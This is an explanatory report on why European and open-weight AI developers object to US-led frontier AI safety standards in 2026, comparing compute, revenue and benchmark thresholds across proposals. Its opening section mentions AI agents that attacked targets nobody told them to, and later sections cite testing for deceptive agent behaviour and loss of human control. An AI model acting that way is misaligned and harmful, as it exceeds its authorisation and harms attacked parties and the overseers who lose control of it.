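# Open-weight and European AI developers' objections to US-led frontier AI standards

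## Who is objecting, and to what?

In 2026 the heads of the leading US AI companies proposed that the United States lead in setting safety standards for the most capable AI models. Several European developers objected, as did companies whose business depends on models that anyone can download. They were more concerned about who would write the rules and whom the rules would suit than about having safety rules at all.

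The disagreement intensified in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the leading US developer Anthropic, argued that AI companies should slow down how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on computer systems by themselves) had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express). On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google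 are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). European companies responded the same month that such a scheme would protect the companies already ahead.

Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries, so in principle it could include French and German ones. But the three companies drafting plans for the standards body are all American-owned. The six companies that signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September are also American-owned. Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

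The objectors make two main complaints:

- Rules built around a few frontier models burden open-weight and smaller developers more than they burden the leaders.
- Standards set in Washington help American companies sell their AI abroad.

The first objection is a charge of regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape a rule or regulator to serve themselves instead of the public. The second concerns dependence on US companies, which already supply much of the AI stack (the chips, data centres, models and applications needed to use AI). Critics fear that American standards would deepen this dependence and weaken AI sovereignty, a country's or region's ability to build, run and control the AI it relies on.

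Neither complaint rejects safety standards as such. On 9 November, three of the objecting companies, Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, signed the Paris Call, a declaration that commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

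### Open-weight and closed models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has about a trillion weights, and Mistral spent two months training it on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can use the model without paying for the training.

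The developer of a closed model therefore keeps the file. Customers send their requests over the internet to the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, block a customer or withdraw the model. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide overnight after the US government placed them under export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

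The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. A hospital or ministry can then run the model on its own machines, without sending its data elsewhere, and train it further on its own documents. No supplier can cut off its access. Users can also train away the developer's safeguards, and TechCentral, a South African technology news site, points out that no authority can recall a model once its weights are public. An open-weight model can come with fewer freedoms than ordinary open-source software, because its developer may keep the training data and code secret or forbid commercial use.

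A closed developer earns money from subscriptions or usage fees, and nobody else can sell the same model without its consent. An open-weight developer gives up that exclusivity. It can still charge for running the model, because few customers own the hardware that a trillion-parameter model needs, and it can sell support, custom versions or commercial rights. But where the release terms allow it, any hosting company can offer the same model at a lower price. Competing open models also put pressure on prices. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Large 4 costs $1.13 per task in a standard set of tests at Mistral's list price, compared with $0.13 for a model of similar total size from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

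Many developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of smaller models but not of their best ones, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs have sold models whose weights they did not publish.

### What "frontier" means, and what a standard can do

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A rule for frontier models needs a threshold, a measured level above which it applies, and proposals differ on what to measure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July plan for a US standards body set off much of this debate, would use scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of ability) that the body would choose and keep up to date, according to his remarks in Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, uses computing power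 instead, covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A model trained very efficiently might score above a benchmark threshold while staying under the computing one, so the two thresholds can cover different models. The body can also reset its benchmark threshold itself, while changing a number in a statute takes an act of the legislature.

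The word "standard" causes at least as much confusion. A technical standard is a written specification of which tests to run, how to run them, and what result counts as a pass, and it is not binding on its own. A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as selling a medicine. A law is passed by a legislature, binds everyone it covers, and usually carries penalties. In practice a standard can become binding, because a law can require a licence and the licence can depend on passing a test that a standards body wrote.

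Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for an outside body to test for dangerous capabilities before release. Later, frontier models would have to pass the tests to be deployed in the US market, and the standard would then function as a licence. Amodei had wanted something closer to a licence from the start. In June, according to TechCentral, he called for a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

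The White House accord, by contrast, is voluntary. Its signatories promise internal controls and outside audits. Tesla Mag notes that the text sets no penalties, though it suggests that some of these steps might eventually belong in law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises this arrangement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* because companies choose their own auditors and don't need a government license. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might still punish a company that broke a public promise. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, criticized voluntary schemes, telling TechCentral that without compulsion the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

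A developer in Paris or Freiburg can ignore a voluntary American standard with only some damage to its reputation. If meeting the standard becomes a condition of sale, ignoring it means giving up the US market.

Who runs the tests also matters. The US government already has a body that evaluates advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 4 August the White House briefed companies on a framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had warned that companies that weren't briefed would struggle to decide whether to opt in if the framework stayed private.

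Hassabis prefers a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to set and enforce the industry's rules, usually under government supervision. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which does this for US brokerage firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body of their own, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they meant to go ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled because it lacked support inside the Trump administration, as Stan explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

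### The companies

Mistral is the best-known objector. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023, after working at Google DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. It makes language models, many of them open-weight, and earns its money from businesses and governments that pay to use them or have them installed and adapted. It has close ties to the French state, including, according to the Armenian site mitk.am, contracts with the national employment agency and the armed forces ministry, and an early investment from Bpifrance, the state investment bank. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, partly from the European Union, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher. Whether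 Mistral counts as a frontier developer therefore depends on the threshold used.

Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, Germany, makes models that generate and edit images. Several of its founders worked on Stable Diffusion, an earlier open image model. The company publishes the weights of some versions of its FLUX models and charges for access to others and for commercial rights.

Hugging Face, which three French founders started in New York, runs the website where developers around the world publish and download open-weight models and datasets. It earns money from paid accounts, services for companies and renting out computing power. If fewer developers published their weights, Hugging Face would have less to host.

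Proton is a Swiss company that sells subscriptions to privacy software, chiefly encrypted email and a virtual private network, and competes with Google in email and online storage. It is not a frontier developer. It launched its AI assistant, Lumo, on open-weight models that others had trained, so it has an interest in a steady supply of them.

On the other side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models in the same two ways, but focuses on business customers. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which Google uses in its own products and sells through its cloud service. Google can fund this work from advertising revenue that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can match. DeepMind began in London and Hassabis is British, yet he argues that the United States should lead because of its technical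 and economic standing, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. He was DeepMind's chief executive when he published his plan. He stepped down in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Both sides have money at stake. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down just as it was winning the race, after two profitable quarters and before a share listing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative US blog, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion after that listing. Even if that figure is only roughly right, Anthropic is worth dozens of times as much as Mistral. It would benefit greatly from rules that kept AI companies in their current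 positions.

The objectors' interests are just as clear. Mistral sells independence from American suppliers, so its warnings about dependence on Washington also promote its product. It has fought European rules too. In 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister working on Mistral's behalf, pressed for a softer EU AI Act, and the EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that the company was defending its business, not the general interest. An argument that benefits Mistral or Anthropic can still be correct, so what matters is the effect the rules would have.

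### June to December 2026

As of early December, no US law binds frontier developers in the way that either Hassabis or Amodei proposed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the September accord as still voluntary and President Trump as wary of anything that might hinder the industry. The politics may shift now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In late November, Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

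| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | TechCentral |
| July | Hassabis's plan for a US standards body | TechCentral |
| 4 August | White House briefing on voluntary model reviews | Semafor |
| Mid-September | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Karpf |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Tesla Mag |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Prime Minister of Canada |
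| 30 November | Amodei's principles for US legislation | Hot Air |
| 4 December | Launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles for AI | The National |

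## What would the US-led proposals require, and of which models?

Between June and November 2026, US company heads, officials and legislators put forward about ten designs for frontier AI rules. They disagreed most over whether anyone should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. Amodei wants a federal agency with that power. OpenAI has twice argued against it, and the White House has so far only asked companies to cooperate. An objection that is strong against one design can therefore be irrelevant to another.

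### Amodei's federal agency

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He used the Federal Aviation Administration as his template for regulation. Until then, Anthropic had mostly campaigned for transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei had thought the risks too poorly understood for anything stricter. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be very good at finding security flaws in software.

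Anthropic (2026) published more detailed terms in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to meet two conditions to fall under the rules:

- It trains models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thinks the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might work better.

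Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and, every six months, a report on their overall risks. They would also bring in at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and publish its own assessment.

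The agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or did not have enough time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict the use of models already on the market.

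However, Anthropic offers these powers as options. Under one version the agency would have to sue, and Anthropic says policymakers could begin with something lighter. Amodei is firmer in his essay, arguing that the government should have the power to block or deter a model's release if outside testing shows unacceptable risks.

The framework has no exemption for open-weight or foreign developers. Amodei has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

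By a rough calculation, Mistral's largest model, Large 4, is close to Anthropic's computing threshold and far below the FRONTIER Act's. Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia processors for two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each processor sustained between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second, a plausible range for recent data-centre chips, the training used between 0.8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Even above the threshold, Mistral would be exempt from Anthropic's rules until its revenue or research spending was also high enough.

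In late November Amodei asked for considerably more than the June framework, which dealt mainly with model releases, although its risk reports also covered some internal use. He now wants mandatory risk assessments for internal training and use too, with government agencies or licensed third parties running the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The government could stop the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

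The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Such a delay would affect a developer that uses its own models to help build new ones, whether or not it published the weights.

### Altman's forum: access for those who follow the rules

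Altman first pitched his proposal for international cooperation to the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. They held a lunch with technology executives at Évian in France on 17 June, days after the export controls on Anthropic's two models. The guests included Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Both were present when the American companies made their case, and both later objected.

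At a private lunch, Amodei told the leaders that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, but exclude China. Altman called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial risk analysis. Accounts of the lunch come from unnamed sources and OpenAI's briefing.

At that briefing, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told reporters he hoped common standards would help ensure that countries kept their access to frontier models, Semafor reported. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 countries created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and its members carry out its recommendations through their own laws.

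In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Its members would include government representatives and independent experts. The forum would also supervise AI companies to protect against commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely, according to *O plano de Sam Altman para "tornar a IA segura para todos"* in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. Altman compared the forum to existing cooperation on aviation safety, financial standards and nuclear energy.

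Altman set no threshold and did not list what a participating company would have to do. The main penalty for a country that stayed out seems to be losing reliable access to American models, which would hurt people who use those models more than companies that compete with them. The country's hospitals might lose ChatGPT, for example, but Mistral could still sell them its own model. Mistral would face more risk if participating countries had to apply the forum's standards to every model sold on their territory, but Altman left unclear whether they would.

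The exchange also works only with closed models, since nobody can withhold weights that are already public.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's plan of 14 July covers open-weight developers in more detail. In the voluntary phase, companies would share a frontier model with the new body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behaviour by AI agents. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community, according to TechCentral.

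If the tests proved reliable and became a condition of entering the US market, they would apply to open and closed models from any country. A French developer that published its weights would face the same tests as Google.

Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, but Hassabis did not define a start-up. Mistral is three years old but already worth billions. If the exemption covers any young company, Mistral could release a frontier model untested. If it covers only companies whose models fall short of the frontier, it adds little, because the benchmark threshold would already exclude them.

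The plan sets no penalty for refusing to be tested during the voluntary phase. Hassabis expects companies to take part because being tested would mark them as important. In the mandatory phase, a company that failed or refused the tests would lose access to the US market. TechCentral points out that he did not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The same problem would arise with any foreign developer that published its weights, since Americans could download them from abroad.

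According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. The blogger thezvi collected several critical responses in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Aaron Scher didn't think the body could enforce a slowdown, and Eli Tyre asked whether a company could avoid review by keeping a powerful model for internal use only. Such a loophole would favour the largest closed developers, because a company that exists to publish its weights gains little from a model it never releases. Amodei's November proposals would close the loophole.

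The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within about a day. Hassabis had hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, but the closest thing to it so far is the private authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

### OpenAI's evaluations and global standards

One of OpenAI's two proposals, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, is a plan for US law. It would build on state safety laws and make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks.

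Anthropic published its framework eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the two companies differ sharply on blocking releases. It also notes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments. The companies also disagree about when federal law should displace state law. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal rules were at least as strict as its own strongest proposals, and only for narrow functions such as testing for catastrophic risks.

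OpenAI's second proposal is international. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, the company calls on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. The standards would cover three areas, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*:

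- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research AI systems do without people
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report safety incidents

CAISI and national industry bodies would do much of the work, together with a network of AI safety institutes in countries including France, Germany, the UK, Japan, India and Kenya. Capability benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. OpenAI wants the people writing the standards to consult both open and closed developers and to avoid favouring particular companies, countries or business models. If they did, the European objection would be much weaker. But CAISI is a US government body, and OpenAI does not say who would judge whether the standards were neutral.

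OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. This does not rule out mandatory evaluations. OpenAI had asked in June for mandatory CAISI evaluations in the United States, and if Congress agreed, CAISI could base them on the same standards. A European developer that wanted American customers might then have to undergo a US evaluation, though under OpenAI's design a bad result would not by itself keep the model off the market.

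OpenAI argues that the United States should lead because it is at the forefront of AI and has influential networks in finance, trade, defence and technology. It warns that those networks may weaken if Washington doesn't lead, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company also wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new security flaws.

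### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September OpenAI promised to work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". It is planning a body with Google and Anthropic, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

As Stan reported, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders also want it to turn the three companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable requirements, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

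The companies were still discussing whether the Authority would test models itself or only write the standards. Prothom Alo also reports that people involved in the plan doubt CAISI has the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. If they are right, that would be a reason to give the Authority its own testers.

The companies had approached two candidates for chief executive: Arati Prabhakar, who used to run the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June. Krishnan had told the Financial Times that AI would have no equivalent of the US drug regulator.

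The Authority is best regarded as a plan, since there is no good evidence that it has opened. One account has it launching in October. But The Information, which broke the story in late September, cited people familiar with the plan in reporting that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The biggest unknown for Mistral or Black Forest Labs is membership. The reports do not explain whether other developers could join, whether they would get a vote, or how the standards would treat open weights. The founders have not set out any enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the Authority could bind only companies that agreed to follow its rules. It could still affect non-members if large customers or insurers began to ask for its approval, or if Congress adopted its standards.

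### What the US government has actually done

The government's measures are much weaker than those the company heads have asked for. In early June President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Free to Build*, an earlier draft reportedly had 90-day reviews, but the White House shelved it in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. By July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

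At the 4 August briefing, the White House told companies that the resulting test programme would exempt open-weight models. Reports differ on whose models it meant:

- Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, reported that open-weight models from Chinese companies would be exempt.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption was for open-weight models made by US companies.

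Both reports would be correct if the programme exempts all open-weight models, and parts of the Bloomberg story describe the exemption in general terms. Neither report mentions European models, and the framework is unpublished, so European developers cannot check how the programme would treat their models.

The main US testing programme is optional and exempts at least some open-weight developers, which weakens the claim that Washington is already burdening them. Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for Amodei. But it may not last, because some officials have considered restricting open-weight models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has separately proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA that would give companies a large say in safety reviews.

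The 308-word White House accord of 29 September calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The text has no deadlines and names no auditors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, which is strongly critical of the accord. It also points out that the signatories already had such controls, while many open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch if Congress made the accord law.

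Amodei signed and welcomed the accord, but he does not think it is enough. He argued in November that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn most of these ideas into lasting obligations, and its members disagree about whom to cover. The FRONTIER Act, which includes a computing threshold, has not become law. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

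A separate House draft from June, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would instead apply its binding requirements to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year to oversee evaluations, and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to AI Central. A revenue threshold burdens small developers less than a computing threshold, because a company can train a large model long before it earns much money. For the same reason, it would not cover a dangerous model made by a company with little revenue.

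Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. In October Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a framework that relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. In a response for the Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' separate rules. Amodei instead wants federal minimums that states can exceed.

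The Business Times reports that lawmakers are also negotiating whether to add three export-control bills, which Amodei supports, to defence legislation that must pass by the end of the year. Those bills concern chips and other advanced technology, so they would not create a testing regime for models.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the rules | Who or what is covered | Voluntary? | Open-weight and foreign models | What happens on failure |
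|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency (June, extended in November) | Congress and a federal agency | Developers above 10^25 operations that also have $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | No | No exemption for either | Fines or a ban on further releases; since November, also a halt to training |
| Altman's forum (June and July) | US-led international forum | No threshold given | Countries and companies choose whether to join | Foreign countries and companies can join; open weights unclear | No assured access to American models |
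| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Industry-funded body under US government oversight | Models above a benchmark threshold; start-ups and academic systems exempt | At first | Both covered | At first nothing; later, exclusion from the US market |
| OpenAI's US blueprint (June) | Congress and CAISI | The most capable frontier models | No | Unclear | CAISI recommends safeguards but cannot block release |
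| OpenAI's global standards (September) | CAISI, foreign safety institutes and industry bodies | Models above a capability threshold | Yes, unless a government makes them law | Open and closed developers consulted; many countries involved | Nothing, unless national law adds a penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No enforcement powers announced |
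| June order and August framework | White House | The most advanced models | Yes | Open-weight models exempt, but reports differ on whose | No penalty reported |
| White House accord (September) | White House and six US companies | The six signatories | Yes | No foreign signatories; open weights unclear | No penalty in the text |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Congress and CAISI | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | No | Unclear | No effect unless enacted |
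| FRONTIER Act (July) | Congress | Developers above 10^26 operations | No | Unclear | No effect unless enacted |
| Senate draft (September) | Congress | Unclear | No | Unclear | Government could block a model, if enacted |

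## Would rules for a few frontier models hold back smaller labs?

Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs objects to "arbitrary thresholds" in rules for frontier AI. The company has only 90 people, according to its *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). Brooks used to run public policy for Stability AI, which made the image model Stable Diffusion. In *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025), he had already warned that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could lead to a kind of digital feudalism.

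Every legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A speed limit of 48 would work about as well as one of 50, and that is no reason to abolish speed limits. The objection that a threshold is arbitrary matters only if the threshold harms companies near it without making anyone much safer, and the argument that it does is mostly about costs.

### Fixed costs, cliffs and delays

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. However many customers it has, a developer needs biologists, suitable tests and weeks of work to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Writing a safety framework and protecting unreleased weights from theft also cost money, whatever the company's size.

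Suppose all this costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a bigger company usually has more models to test and more staff and data centres to secure.

A threshold adds a second problem, because a company can face the whole cost at once when it crosses. Suppose the $10 million duty starts at $500 million of revenue, and the company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would then need another $50 million of sales to pay for compliance. A challenger faces this cost while it is trying to catch up with leaders that passed the threshold long ago. Few AI companies would turn down growth to save $10 million, since investors value them mainly for growth. They would more likely cover the cost by moving money and engineers away from research.

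Delays matter because the leading model is usually overtaken quickly. The lead on one broad index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day wait before release would take up more than half of that time. Google can cover its costs from advertising during the wait, but a lab with one important launch a year has to pay its staff and computing bills from sales of older models or investors' money.

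But a wait that applies to every competitor doesn't change their order. Hassabis's plan asks for access up to 30 days before release, and developers can do some of the testing while they prepare a launch, so the actual delay could be shorter. The delay argument is strongest where testers have a queue and take the largest companies' models first.

### How each threshold treats a small but capable lab

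A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given piece of text, which in many recent models are a small part of the total. A token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations are for running the model on the token, and the other four are for calculating how to adjust the weights.

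As an illustration, take a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This model is just above a threshold of 10^25 and far below one of 10^26. To reach the higher threshold with a model of the same size, the lab would need about 167 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as this one used. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act differ on which of the two thresholds to use, and that choice determines whether a lab of this kind has any duties.

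Computing power is easy to measure and a developer can predict it before training starts, but it is a poorer guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the lower threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. A computing threshold would probably have missed R1, the open model that came closest to the frontier.

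A fixed compute threshold also catches more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. By comparison, a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to the paper. A rule meant for a few frontier models could therefore end up covering dozens of ordinary ones unless somebody keeps raising the threshold.

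A revenue threshold especially favours open-weight developers, whose models can be popular without earning much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026 were open-weight, yet closed providers took 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025. The figures come from different years, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

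Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover some of the dangerous models that a revenue threshold misses. It could matter for Mistral, whose September fundraising might allow it to exceed the spending limit before it exceeds the revenue limit.

A benchmark threshold tracks capability more closely than other thresholds do, so it is the most likely to cover a small lab with a very good model. How many open-weight developers it would cover depends on how far their models are behind the frontier.

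Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If a standards body set its threshold at the level the frontier had reached 90 days earlier, Kimi would narrowly avoid testing. If it used the level from six months earlier, both models would need testing, with Ergo over the threshold by about five days. Brooks's word "arbitrary" seems fair here, since there is no obvious safety reason to prefer either cut-off.

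The choice of tests matters as well:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap in general capability at four months in May 2026. In October it found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.
- A report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware.
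- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The last difference may arise because developers can tune their models to test questions they have seen. If so, a body that kept its questions secret would find fewer open models near the frontier, and would therefore exempt more open models.

The table applies the thresholds to three imaginary developers. Its benchmark threshold is the level frontier models had reached six months earlier.

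| | Small, capable lab | Rich company with a weak model | Market leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Annual revenue | $200 million | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Distance behind the frontier | 4 months | 12 months | None |
| Above 10^25 operations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26 operations? | No | No | Yes |
| Above $500 million in revenue? | No | Yes | Yes |
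| Above the benchmark threshold? | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule with thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue would cover only the market leader. The two best-known state laws work roughly this way.

### The tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that it controls or that control it.

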